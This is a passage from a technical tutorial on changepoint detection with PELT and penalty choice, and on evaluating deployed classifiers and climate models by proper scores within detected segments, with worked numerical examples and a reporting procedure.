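Suppose a segmentation places m cuts in a record of N days. Each segment gets a cost C, which is low when one simple description fits all its days. The best segmentation minimizes

C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + C(segment m + 1) + βm,

where β is a penalty for each cut. Without the penalty, extra cuts could only improve the fit, and giving every day its own segment would always achieve the lowest total.

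The usual cost is minus twice the log-likelihood, where the likelihood is the probability that the best-fitting model gives to the data in the segment. This cost is therefore twice the total log score of the best constant forecast for the segment. If k events happen in n days, the best constant forecast is r = k/n, and the cost is

C = 2n[−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)].

That is twice the number of days times the entropy at rate r. The algorithm chooses r after seeing the outcomes and does not use the deployed model's forecasts.

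Suppose a record has 10 events in its first 100 days and 40 in the next 100. With a single forecast of 0.25 for all 200 days, twice the negative log-likelihood is 224.9. With forecasts of 0.1 for the first half and 0.4 for the second, it is 65.0 + 134.6 = 199.6, a reduction of 25.3. A common penalty for adding a cut is 2 ln N, which is 10.6 for N = 200 days, so the cut is worth making. With only 20 days at each rate, and 2 and 8 events, the reduction is 5.1 and the penalty is 7.4, so the algorithm makes no cut. At these two rates, each side needs about 34 days before the reduction exceeds the penalty.

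The gain is a divergence between the segments. It equals twice the total divergence term of a forecaster who issued the pooled rate of 0.25 throughout. That term is 0.072 per day in the first half and 0.054 in the second. In *DNA Segmentation as A Model Selection Process*, Wentian Li writes the same quantity as 2N times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the pooled data minus the average entropy of the segments. Li was looking for borders between regions of a DNA sequence, where each outcome is one of four bases, but the algebra is the same.

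The cost can also be the sum of squared errors, which equals the total Brier score of the best constant forecast. In the example, cutting the record in two lowers this cost from 37.5 to 33.0. The reduction of 4.5 is 0.0225 per day, which is exactly the resolution of a forecaster who knows only which segment each day belongs to. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2024) gives the standard penalty for squared error as 2σ² ln N, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The penalty here is about 1.7, which is less than the reduction, so the Brier cost also favours the cut.

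*Evaluation of time series models under non-stationarity* (Erhardt, Czado and Thorarinsdottir, 2017) fits a normal distribution to each segment of a numeric series. The cost function is twice the total log score of that distribution and responds to changes in the mean, the variance or both.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty of 2 ln N comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ln N for each extra parameter. Li counts the position of the cut as a parameter, so a cut in a yes-or-no series adds two parameters, the position and a second event rate. Erhardt and colleagues count the same way and use a penalty of 3 ln N, for a mean, a variance and a position.

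A much smaller penalty would produce cuts from pure noise. An algorithm that searches every stretch of a series with a constant mean will find some with an unusually high or low average. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz explain that in normal noise, fitting the most extreme stretch separately reduces the squared error by roughly 2σ² ln N. This reduction grows with the length of the record, so any fixed penalty eventually becomes too small. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses a fixed penalty of 2 per parameter, or 4 for a cut in a yes-or-no series, so it often makes too many cuts. On the 48,502 bases of the virus lambda phage, Li found that BIC gave six segments and AIC gave far too many. Penalties well above 2 ln N also prevent cuts from noise, but they make the algorithm miss more real changes.

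These results assume that the record grows without limit while its changepoints stay far apart, and Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz advise users to take them "with a pinch of salt". They recommend comparing the segmentations that different penalties produce, and *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) gives an efficient way to do so. The cut in the 200-day example remains at any penalty below 25.3.

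In very long records, many real changes are detectable but too small to matter. If an event rate moves from 10 to 10.5 percent with a million cases on each side, the gain is about 136 and the penalty only 29. Li found this problem in a stretch of human DNA 3.7 million bases long, which BIC split into 1,260 segments. He ranked the cuts by the percentage by which each gain exceeded its threshold. The borders between the four main regions stood out, with gains more than 17,000 percent above the threshold. The gain for the cut in the 200-day record is 139 percent above its threshold. An operator of a busy classifier could use the same ranking to ignore real but trivial cuts.

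### Optimal partitioning and PELT

A 200-day record has 2¹⁹⁹ possible segmentations, far too many to try one by one. An algorithm called optimal partitioning finds the best one by solving a series of smaller problems. Let F(t) be the lowest total cost for the first t days. If the last cut comes after day s, the best choice for the days up to s doesn't depend on anything later, so

F(t) = minimum over s < t of [F(s) + C(days s + 1 to t) + β].

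The recursion starts from F(0) = −β to cancel the penalty for the first segment, which needs no cut. The algorithm stores the best s for each t, then uses these values to trace the cuts back from day N, last to first.

Consider six days with the outcomes no, no, no, yes, yes, yes, and a penalty of 2 ln 6 = 3.58. The first three days cost nothing, because a forecast of zero fits them perfectly. On day 4 the algorithm compares four totals:

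| Last cut | Total cost on day 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.50 |
| After day 1 | 7.40 |
| After day 2 | 6.36 |
| After day 3 | 3.58 |

So F(4) = 3.58, with a cut after day 3. On day 6, the same cut still gives a total of 3.58, compared with 8.32 for no cut, and the algorithm returns two segments of three days.

Each new day requires a comparison with all earlier days, so the work grows with the square of N. In 2012, Killick and colleagues published a faster version called PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time". It permanently drops a candidate s at day t if

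F(s) + C(days s + 1 to t) > F(t).

The proof uses the fact that splitting a segment never raises its cost before the penalty, because each part can use its own best forecast. For any later day T, the total with the last cut at s is F(s) + C(days s + 1 to T) + β. This is at least F(s) + C(days s + 1 to t) + C(days t + 1 to T) + β, which by the test is more than F(t) + C(days t + 1 to T) + β, the total with the last cut at t. A last cut at t therefore beats a last cut at s, whatever the data after day t. In the six-day example, PELT drops the cut after day 1 when it reaches day 4, because 0 + 3.82 exceeds 3.58.

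Pruning speeds up the search without changing the result. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014) notes that PELT's running time grows in proportion to N under certain conditions, most importantly that the number of changepoints also grows in proportion to N. In a stable record, PELT can discard few candidates, and its running time may still grow with the square of N. Without pruning, ten years of daily data need about 6.7 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly, but a million individual cases would need 500 billion.

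### Minimum segment length

The six-day example also shows a weakness of the likelihood cost. A one-day segment always fits perfectly, so a single event was enough to make the algorithm cut on day 4. The same can happen in a long record. If the only event in N days falls on the last day, a single constant forecast has a cost slightly above 2 ln N, and putting that day in its own segment reduces the cost to zero. This reduction always exceeds the standard penalty. For N = 200, the reduction is 12.6 and the penalty is 10.6. An operator who reran the segmentation every morning would therefore see a new regime the first time a rare event happened, whether or not the event rate had changed.

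A minimum segment length prevents this. Erhardt and colleagues require at least 11 observations per segment. Under that rule, the lone event in the 200-day record yields a gain of only 5.9, so the algorithm makes no cut. But the algorithm also can't detect a real change in the last ten days of the record. A minimum length also delays pruning a little, because the cut at t that would replace s isn't allowed until enough days have followed it.

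### Binary segmentation

Binary segmentation is an older and simpler method. It finds the best single cut in the whole record, keeps it if the gain is large enough, and then repeats the search in each part. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz note that it is fast and easy to program, and that it ranks its cuts by importance. However, it never moves or removes a cut once made, and its first step fits a single change to data that may contain several.

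Suppose the event rate is 0.1 for 100 days, 0.4 for the next 100, and 0.1 for the last 100. A temporary fault in a deployed model would produce this pattern. The best single cut gains 10.3, less than the penalty of 2 ln 300 = 11.4, so binary segmentation stops and reports no change. The two correct cuts together gain 35.6, more than their joint penalty of 22.8, and PELT finds both. Wild binary segmentation, a variant of binary segmentation, is less likely to miss such changes because it searches many random intervals, but its result can depend on how many intervals it draws.

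### How precise the dates are

Even an exact algorithm can misplace a change, because a cut at the wrong date may fit slightly better than one at the true date. When the rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.4, the ten days after the change contain two events or fewer in about one record in six. In that case, with both rates known, a cut ten days late fits better than a cut at the true date. More data from months earlier or later would hardly help, because only the days near the change carry information about its date. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz point out more generally that the error in the date, counted in observations, does not shrink as the record gets longer. A segment may therefore include some days from the neighbouring regime, and its average score will then mix the two regimes.

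### Which series to cut

The examples so far have segmented the outcomes, but a monitoring record contains several other series that can be segmented. They respond to different changes, and some don't need labels (the true outcomes).

| Series | Changes it can show | Changes it misses | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Covariate shift, most prior shifts, broken data feeds | Changes in the relation between input and outcome | No |
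| Forecasts | Input changes that affect the forecasts, model updates | Changes in the relation, input changes that the model ignores | No |
| Outcomes | Changes in the event rate | Changes in the relation that leave the event rate the same | Yes |
| Scores | Changes in the average penalty, whether from entropy or divergence | Changes whose effects on the penalty cancel | Yes |
| PIT values | Forecast distributions becoming too high, too low, too wide or too narrow | Loss of information in forecasts that stay calibrated | Yes |

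In the hospital's concept shift, the true probability becomes 0.3 every morning while the model still alternates between 0.1 and 0.5. The expected Brier score rises, so splitting the score series into segments can show when the change happened. Splitting the inputs, forecasts or outcomes would not reveal it.

A changepoint method applied to scores can miss a real change. Suppose a model forecasts 0.3 on half of all days and 0.7 on the rest, and both forecasts match the true probabilities. The true probabilities then rise to 0.5 and 0.9. The expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.29 on the low-forecast days and falls to 0.13 on the others, so its average stays at 0.21. The share of days with each possible score also stays the same, so even a method that compared whole distributions of scores would miss the change. The log score has the same problem here. The average forecast error, y −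 p, would reveal the change because it moves from 0 to 0.2.

Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, raise a similar objection to monitoring the misclassification rate, which may not move when the relation between input and outcome changes. They track the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which statisticians call the Fisher score. It equals minus the gradient of the log score. It averages zero if the model is correct, and under fairly general conditions its mean changes when the relation changes. For a logistic regression, the gradient for one case is y − p multiplied by each input. A hospital model with a constant and an indicator for busy mornings would produce two series. The first is the plain error y − p, which reveals the change that did not show in the scores. The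 second is the error on busy mornings and zero on quiet ones, and its average would move from 0 to −0.1 in the hospital's concept shift, where the plain errors cancel. The method needs labels and access to the model's parameters, and a hospital that buys its classifier from a vendor may not have that access.

For forecasts of a number, PIT values have an advantage over scores because a pure change in entropy won't produce a cut as long as the forecasts stay correct. However, the loss of an input won't produce a cut either if the model falls back on wide but calibrated forecasts. PIT values aren't normally distributed, and scores seldom are. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) combines PELT with a cost that doesn't assume a particular distribution.

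Forecasts are a useful series to segment when labels arrive late. If the hospital's bed-count feed fails and the model issues 0.3 every day, the average forecast does not change, but the variance drops from 0.04 to zero. A cost based only on the mean would miss this. The normal cost also depends on the variance, but it includes the logarithm of the variance, so it becomes minus infinity when all values in a segment are equal. The software therefore needs to set a minimum variance.

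Which series to cut depends on what the segments are for. Cutting the score series gives stretches with a stable average score, but some cuts will mark harder days rather than a worse model. Dating the start of a fault requires cutting a series of forecast errors, gradients or PIT values. Cuts based on outcomes also affect later statistics. Valiollahi Mehrizi and Chenouri (2021) point out in *Valid Post-Detection Inference for Change Points Identified Using Trend Filtering* that inference is invalid if it treats detected changepoints as fixed in advance.

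### Drift and seasons

These methods assume that each segment is constant apart from independent noise, and they work well when that is true. Erhardt and colleagues simulated 200 observations with changes after the 80th and 130th, and PELT found two changepoints in nearly all of 10,000 repetitions.

They also simulated a smooth trend over 200 observations, with the mean rising from 0 to about 2.5 and the spread growing. PELT made between four and eight cuts, although the data had no abrupt changes. In a two-year seasonal cycle of 730 daily values, it made between 24 and 34 cuts, so a typical segment lasted three or four weeks. This was acceptable for their purpose because they used the segments to set the width of scoring windows, which only required the data to be roughly constant within each segment. An operator who treated each cut as a separate event would be looking for causes that don't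 exist.

Noisy outcomes can produce the opposite error, a missed change. If an event rate climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.4 over 200 days and the events follow it closely, the best cut gains about 6.1, less than the penalty of 10.6. The algorithm reports no change, although the event has become four times as likely. If the same climb takes 1,000 days, the best single cut gains about 30, more than the penalty of 13.8. That cut falls near the middle of the climb, although the rate doesn't jump there.

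Frequent changes are also hard to detect. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated 200 noisy values that switched between two levels every ten observations. A criterion close to BIC detected none of the 19 changes, although they were fairly easy to see. Each cut improved the fit of only a few observations but added the full penalty.

When the operator knows about a pattern in advance, the simplest remedy is to remove it before segmenting the record. For example, fitting a seasonal model and segmenting the residuals stops ordinary winters from producing changepoints. PELT would otherwise treat each winter as a new regime, because its objective function doesn't account for a segment's similarity to earlier ones.

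### Autocorrelation

Autocorrelation means that values close together in time resemble each other. If an intensive care unit is full today, it will probably be nearly full tomorrow, so full days come in runs. An algorithm that assumes the days are independent can mistake such a run for a new regime.

Even weak autocorrelation can produce too many cuts. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz analysed measurements from a probe lowered down a borehole, where the signal jumps as the probe enters a new layer of rock. After they removed outliers, the correlation between neighbouring noise values was only about 0.14. PELT with the standard penalty made 32 cuts, while 13 looked right by eye. When they fixed the number of cuts at 13, the best segmentation placed them well. But a plausible number of cuts does not guarantee good locations. *Generalised mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time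 series data* (2024) reports that, in simulations with autocorrelated data, one method estimated the number of changepoints very well, but its most frequent cut was far from any true changepoint.

One remedy is to multiply the penalty by 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), where ρₖ is the correlation between values k days apart. If the correlations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, the factor is 3. In the 200-day example, the penalty would rise from 10.6 to 31.8, and the gain of 25.3 would no longer justify a cut.

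*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a simulation study of ecological monitoring, sets PELT's penalty using a noise variance estimated from the differences between neighbouring values. This keeps real jumps from inflating the estimate, but autocorrelation shrinks those differences. At a correlation of 0.6, the strongest in the study, the estimated variance would be only 40 percent of the true one, and the penalty would shrink in the same proportion.

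Another approach is to model the dependence. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) predicts each value from the ones before it and applies PELT to the prediction errors, which reduces the overcounting. For sequences of symbols, *Extending the Recursive Jensen-Shannon Segmentation of Biological Sequences* (2009) lets the probability of each symbol depend on the preceding ones and measures the gain from a cut as before. However, *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (2015) found that removing autocorrelation can create false cuts close to the true ones, so it deletes very short segments afterwards. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) reports that correcting for autocorrelation that isn't there lowers the chance of detecting a weak change but makes little difference when the change is strong.

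The errors y − p of a deployed model may already be a suitable series to segment. If the model's forecasts equal the true probabilities given everything that has happened so far, its errors are uncorrelated, even when the outcomes depend strongly on the past. An operator who segments the errors of a good model therefore has no reason to raise the penalty to allow for correlation. If the errors are correlated, the model is not using information from recent days, and retraining it may be more useful than adjusting the penalty.

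## Scoring inside detected windows

The segments that PELT finds can serve as windows for scoring. Erhardt and colleagues used them to compare climate models. Unlike a deployed classifier, a climate model gives no probabilities, only one simulated temperature for each day. Its simulated Marches should vary as real Marches do, but its temperature for 3 March 1974 isn't expected to match the observed one. The evaluator therefore has one simulated series and one observed series, but no forecast distribution to score.

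One option is to treat each simulated value as the forecast for its day. The CRPS of a single value is its distance from the outcome, so this score penalizes the model for missing daily weather that it was not designed to predict. Another option is to pool all the simulated values into one distribution and score every observation against it. This assumes a stationary climate, and a January temperature would be scored against a forecast that includes simulated July values.

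### The moving score

Erhardt and colleagues took a middle course. They assumed that both series are roughly stationary within a short window around each day t. The simulated values in the window then act as a sample from the model's distribution for that day, and the moving score is the score of this sample against the day's observation. For m simulated values x₁, …, xₘ and an observation y, the CRPS is

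(1/m) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2m²) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The first term is the average distance from the simulated values to the observation. The second is half the average distance between simulated values, and subtracting it lowers the score more when those values are more spread out. If the window holds 9, 10 and 14 degrees and the observation is 11, the two terms are 2 and 1.11, and the score is 0.89.

*Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) shows that the average of these scores over one fixed segment equals a divergence between the simulated and observed distributions plus a term that depends only on the observations. The average score and the divergence therefore rank models identically. For the CRPS, the divergence is the integral of the squared difference between the two distribution functions.

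Without the square, the distance looks just as sensible but isn't proper. Suppose the truth is uniform between 0 and 1 and there is one observation. A model that always produces 0.5 has an expected distance of 1/4, which is lower than the true distribution's 1/3.

### Three ways to draw the windows

Erhardt and colleagues ran PELT once, on the observed series, so that every model was scored on the same windows. They tried three rules for turning segments into windows. The table applies each rule to day 80 of a 200-day record, cut after days 80 and 130 into segments of 80, 50 and 70 days.

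| Windows | Rule | Window for day 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping, fixed width | Centre a window on each day, about as wide as the median segment | Days 46 to 114 |
| Overlapping, varying width | Centre a window on each day, with a width interpolated between the lengths of nearby segments | Days 50 to 110 |
| Disjoint | Use the segment that contains the day | Days 1 to 80 |

Day 80 is the last day of its regime, so about half of each overlapping window centred on it comes from after the change. Overlapping windows also have to stay symmetric and inside the record, so they get shorter near both ends, and the window for the final day holds a single value.

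### A test with known changes

In their first simulation, Erhardt and colleagues compared five models over 10,000 repetitions. The observations came from a normal distribution whose mean was 0, then 1, then 0 again, with changes after days 80 and 130. The standard deviation was 0.9 in the first two regimes and 0.3 in the last. One model was the true distribution. Of the other four, one had a constant mean of 0.25, one had a constant standard deviation of 0.6, one had both, and one had a constant standard deviation and a mean that was off by 0.1. The table gives the average CRPS of each model.

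| Model | Theory | Disjoint | Varying width | Fixed width | Whole record | Point by point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.473 | 0.779 |
| Constant spread | 0.410 | 0.411 | 0.439 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.749 |
| Constant spread, mean slightly off | 0.414 | 0.417 | 0.447 | 0.449 | 0.480 | 0.753 |
| Constant mean | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.479 | 0.850 |
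| Constant mean and spread | 0.482 | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.483 | 0.821 |

All three kinds of window rank the models correctly on average. Disjoint segments come closest to the theoretical values, as expected when the changes are abrupt and PELT finds them. With fixed windows of 69 days, 118 of the 200 days have a window that includes data from another regime, and near the changes the overlapping windows rank the models incorrectly.

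Pooling the whole record ranks the true model first, but it narrows the gap between the best and worst scores from 0.093 to 0.010 and reverses the correct order of the third and fourth models. Point-by-point scoring ranks the true model third. With only one simulated value per day, it does not reward spread, so the best-scoring simulation would have no variability.

The averages also don't show how much the true model's own score changes. A perfect normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, which is 0.508 in the first two regimes and 0.169 in the last. A chart of the moving score would show a large improvement after day 130, even though the model was perfect throughout.

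In the same simulation, Erhardt and colleagues also scored the models by the squared error of the window mean. In disjoint segments, the constant-spread model scored 0.556, slightly better than the 0.558 expected from a forecaster who knew the true mean. Estimating the mean from a sample should have made the score worse. The score was probably better because PELT uses the outcomes to set the segments, so it tends to put days near a change into whichever segment they happen to resemble.

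### When too little spread wins

In the second simulation, the mean and the standard deviation both rose smoothly over 200 days. A model with the right mean but too little spread had a theoretical CRPS of 0.119, worse than the true model's 0.116. All three kinds of window reversed this ranking. The narrow model scored 0.119 and the true model 0.120 on disjoint segments, and they scored 0.122 and 0.124 on both kinds of overlapping window.

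Part of the cause is a known bias in the sample formula. Its double sum includes each simulated value paired with itself, at a distance of zero, so the average distance is too small and the formula subtracts too little for spread. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, show that this raises the expected score by E|X₁ − X₂|/(2m), where X₁ and X₂ are two different simulated values. This extra penalty is larger for models whose simulated values vary more.

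For a perfect model, the score over a window of m independent values is too high by a fraction 1/m. The excess is 9 percent for a window of 11 days, the shortest segment that Erhardt and colleagues allowed. It is 100 percent for a single value, which is why the true model's point-by-point score of 0.779 is twice the theoretical 0.389.

The corrected CRPS divides the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m², which leaves self-pairs out of the average. In the example with 9, 10 and 14 degrees, the credit for spread rises from 1.11 to 1.67 and the score falls from 0.89 to 0.33. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the simulated values come from the same distribution as the outcome. The corrected CRPS is fair when the simulated values are independent. Under the uncorrected version, the best-scoring normal model has only 0.38 of the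 true standard deviation if it supplies two values, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The correction needs at least two values, and Ferro shows that no useful fair score exists for a single value.

The bias is too small to explain the whole reversal in the trend simulation. In a 25-day window, it adds about 0.0046 to the true model's score and 0.0035 to the narrow model's. The difference is little more than a third of the theoretical gap between the two models. Overlapping windows shrink near the end of the record, where the spread is greatest, and this probably adds to the true model's disadvantage. The trend also helps the narrow model, even if the formula is corrected. When the mean climbs within a window, the pooled values are more spread out than on any single day, which makes up for some of the spread the narrow model lacks.

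The correction also assumes that values are independent, which daily temperatures aren't. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) shows that the corrected formula is biased when simulated values depend on one another. Warm days tend to follow warm days, so the values in a short window lie closer together than independent draws would. If every pair had a correlation of 0.2, a perfect normal model's corrected score would still be about 11 percent too high. Longer windows would reduce this error, but they would also include more days when the climate may have been different.

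Forecasters don't always apply the correction. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which evaluates a weather model, keeps the uncorrected CRPS because the model's simulated forecasts aren't independent draws and because users receive a finite set of them. With around 50 simulations, the difference between the corrected and uncorrected scores is small. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes another weakness of the corrected score. If all the simulated values but one equal the observation, the remaining one can take any value without changing the score. The paper's remedy is a weighted mix of the corrected and uncorrected scores.

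The third simulation had a seasonal cycle over 730 days. CRPS ranked the models correctly in all three kinds of window, but the true model's lead over one with the wrong spread was between 0.001 and 0.003, compared with 0.005 in theory. Disjoint segments were the least accurate here because the mean kept moving inside each segment. They gave the true model a CRPS of 0.657, compared with a theoretical 0.600.

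### Four climate models

Erhardt and colleagues then evaluated four regional climate models, from Danish, Dutch, German and Swedish institutes, on daily mean temperatures in Europe from 1961 to 1990. They used 10,937 grid points, so each model run required about 120 million daily scores. A regional model needs conditions at the edges of its map, and each model ran with two sets, one from ERA-40, which reconstructs the actual weather from observations, and one from ECHAM5, a global climate model that generates its own weather. The table gives the average CRPS in degrees. The moving score uses overlapping windows of varying width.

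| Model | ECHAM5, moving | ECHAM5, point by point | ERA-40, moving | ERA-40, point by point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 2.70 | 4.57 | 1.94 | 2.02 |
| Dutch | 2.41 | 4.17 | 1.96 | 2.11 |
| German | 2.48 | 4.07 | 2.05 | 2.24 |
| Swedish | 2.45 | 3.99 | 1.98 | 1.99 |

The Dutch model has the best moving score with ECHAM5, and the Danish model has the best with ERA-40. The Swedish model has the best point-by-point score in both cases. The other two kinds of window gave the same rankings as the one in the table.

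Nobody knows the true ranking, so we can't tell from the disagreement alone which method is right. The case for moving scores is strong with ECHAM5, because a point-by-point score compares real days with unrelated simulated ones. With ERA-40, the simulated weather partly follows the real weather, and it is reasonable to ask how closely. The top three moving scores are also within 0.04 degrees of each other.

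Erhardt and colleagues also compared the models' linear temperature trends, which ranked the models in a different order again. The Danish model with ECHAM5 had the smallest trend error, 0.14 degrees per decade against 0.25 to 0.28 for the others, but the worst moving score of the four. Scores over windows a few weeks long measure whether a model has the right distribution of temperatures for the time of year, and a small error in the long-term trend hardly affects that.

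The moving scores were better in summer than in winter. If winter temperatures vary more, even a perfect model scores worse in winter, as the true model did in the noisier regimes of the first simulation. The scores alone therefore don't support Erhardt and colleagues' conclusion that performance was better in summer. However, the seasonal swing was larger with ECHAM5 than with ERA-40. Both sets of runs were scored against the same observations, so this difference must come from the runs themselves.

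### A classifier already has forecasts

Erhardt and colleagues left yes-or-no outcomes to future work. In their climate problem, the window supplies the forecast distribution. A classifier already issues a probability for every case, so an operator applying their method can score each probability against the outcome and use the window only to choose which scores to average.

Applying the climate method unchanged to the hospital model would be a mistake. Pooling the model's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 within a window would replace them all with 0.3 and raise the expected Brier score from 0.17 to 0.21, as the failed bed-count feed did.

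Scoring first and then averaging also avoids the bias towards too little spread. If the window is fixed in advance, the average stays valid even when the window mixes two regimes.

The small-sample bias returns if the probability comes from a few random draws, as when a system generates five yes-or-no answers and reports the share of yeses. Ferro and colleagues show that m independent draws raise the expected Brier score by Q(1 − Q)/m, where Q is the chance of a yes on each draw. With Q = 0.3 and five draws, the increase is 0.042. In Ferro's extreme case, an event has a probability of 1/4 and the forecast is a single draw from the true distribution. Its expected score is 3/8, worse than the 1/4 from always answering no. Correcting for the number of draws is useful for judging what the system could achieve with more of them. An operator whose staff act on the reported share should leave the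 score uncorrected, because the noise in the forecast affects their decisions.

### Equal weight for every case

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues note that a divergence has the advantage of a natural best value of zero. Erhardt and colleagues warn that averaging divergences across windows can give observations unequal weight if the windows overlap or differ in size, which "may destroy the propriety of the metric". In a 200-day record with every possible 30-day window, day 1 belongs to one window and day 100 to thirty. Averaging the means of disjoint segments also weights days unequally when the segments differ in length. If one segment lasts 11 days and another 200, each day in the short one counts about 18 times as much as a day in the long one.

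Unequal weights preserve propriety if the evaluator fixes them before seeing the outcomes. The true probability still minimizes each day's expected penalty, because multiplying the penalty by thirty doesn't change which forecast minimizes it. But PELT chooses the segments after seeing the data, so the weights may depend on the outcomes, in which case this argument fails. Erhardt and colleagues' moving scores avoid unequal weights by scoring each observation once. A classifier's operator can do the same by averaging over cases instead of windows.

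### The procedure

For a deployed classifier, the method comes down to these steps:

1. Score each case against its own forecast. For the log score, fix the clipping limits in advance.
2. Choose the series to cut, the penalty and the minimum segment length before looking at any averages. Then run PELT.
3. Count the cases, events and non-events in each segment, and mark any segment that has too few.
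4. Average the scores in each segment, giving every case the same weight.
5. Report each average with the segment's dates and counts, its event rate, an estimate of the entropy and an interval.
6. Repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower penalty, and again without the ten or so days on either side of each cut, whose regime is uncertain.
7. If someone needs one figure for the whole record, average over all cases.

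Disjoint segments work better for this purpose than overlapping windows because each average then covers a separate stretch of time. A symmetric window would also leave the most recent day, often the one of most interest, with only one score to average.

### How many cases a segment needs

The climate study's minimum of 11 observations is far too low for judging a classifier. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published medical models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a similar rule of 100 events and 100 non-events, preferably more than 250 of each, but reports that simulating the specific model gave more reliable answers than any such rule.

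*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* shows why small samples mislead. It plots 100 simulated calibration curves for a covid-19 model, each from 100 patients with about 43 events. The curves scatter widely around the diagonal even though the simulation assumed that the model's probabilities were correct.

At an event rate of 30 percent, the hospital would need about eleven months to collect 100 events. At 2 percent it would need nearly 14 years, and few regimes last that long. A classifier with a thousand cases a day would collect 100 events in five days at the 2 percent rate.

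Estimating the average score takes fewer cases than estimating a calibration curve. The hospital model's daily Brier score has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so a 95 percent interval of ±0.04 takes about 85 days of data and one of ±0.02 takes about 340. An operator can decide the smallest change that would matter and calculate from it how many days are needed. Merging a segment that is too short with its neighbour would mix data from before and after a detected change, so it is better to publish the number of cases in each segment and call the short segment's score provisional.

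### What to report beside each score

A simple 95 percent interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n scores in the segment. It is too narrow if the scores are positively correlated, and it doesn't account for PELT having chosen the segment from the data. It can also mislead when the segment contains no events. If a model forecasts a probability of 0.02 each day for 30 days and no event occurs, every Brier score is 0.0004 and the interval has zero width, though an event rate of 9 percent would still produce 30 days without an event about one time in 17. The number of events therefore has to appear next to the interval.

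The entropy at the event rate r gives a first estimate of difficulty. For the Brier score, this entropy is r(1 − r). It is an upper bound on the entropy term, because a perfect forecaster with access to the inputs would usually do better. Dimitriadis and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.211 for their solar flare data, and the Korean agency's Brier score of 0.184 looks only modestly better than that.

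Dimitriadis and colleagues estimate miscalibration without arbitrary bins by using isotonic regression, which replaces the forecasts with the best-fitting event frequencies that never fall as the forecast rises. In the six-day hospital record, the three lowest forecasts preceded no events, the forecast of 0.40 preceded one, and the two forecasts of 0.70 preceded one between them. The event frequency falls from 1 at 0.40 to 1/2 at 0.70, so the method pools those three days and gives each a value of 2/3. This lowers the mean Brier score from 0.165 to 0.111, so the miscalibration estimate is 0.054. The constant forecast of 1/3 scores 0.222, so the estimated resolution is 0.222 − 0.111 = 0.111.

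Six days are too few for those estimates to be reliable. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which uses the same decomposition, cautions that the isotonic fit can be optimistic in finite samples. It also compares the parts only within each dataset, since the uncertainty term changes with the share of each class. Comparisons between segments with different event rates need the same care.

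Isotonic regression can't show how much better a forecast from the same inputs might have been. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) divides the expected score into miscalibration, information lost between the inputs and the forecast, and uncertainty that remains given the inputs. In the paper's example, the true probability is 0.9 for half of the cases and 0.1 for the other half, and the model always issues 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25 comes from lost information, which recalibration can't recover. Estimating this loss requires a stand-in for the true probabilities, such as a stronger model fitted to the same inputs.

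The next table shows such a report for an invented 400-day hospital record with cuts after days 200 and 320. The model forecasts a probability of 0.1 on quiet mornings and 0.5 on busy ones throughout.

| Days | Events | Event rate | Brier score | Entropy at the event rate | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.170 ± 0.026 | 0.210 | 0 |
| 201–320 | 36 | 0.30 | 0.250 ± 0.046 | 0.210 | 0.040 |
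| 321–400 | 32 | 0.40 | 0.210 ± 0.030 | 0.240 | 0 |

In the middle segment, quiet and busy mornings had the same event rate, and the model scored worse than a constant forecast of 0.3 (0.250 against 0.210). Both forecasts were scored on the same outcomes, so comparing them day by day uses more of the information in the data. The average daily difference between their scores is 0.040 ± 0.033, which excludes zero, even though the interval around the model's own score includes 0.210.

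The last segment scores worse than the first only because more of its mornings were busy. Each of the three segments has fewer than 100 events, so the miscalibration figures are the least reliable in the table. An operator would want more evidence than the 0.040 before replacing the model.

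## Choosing how much of the past to average for a current score

An operator deciding whether to keep a model in service needs to know its expected score today. Scores from old regimes matter only if they help estimate it. Averaging over more days averages out more of the noise in single scores, but also includes days when the expected score may have been different.

### Bias and noise

Let μⱼ be the expected score on day j, let t be today, and let μ̂ₖ be the average score over the last k days, including today. The error of this average is

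μ̂ₖ − μₜ = [μ̂ₖ − mean of μⱼ over the window] + [mean of μⱼ over the window − μₜ].

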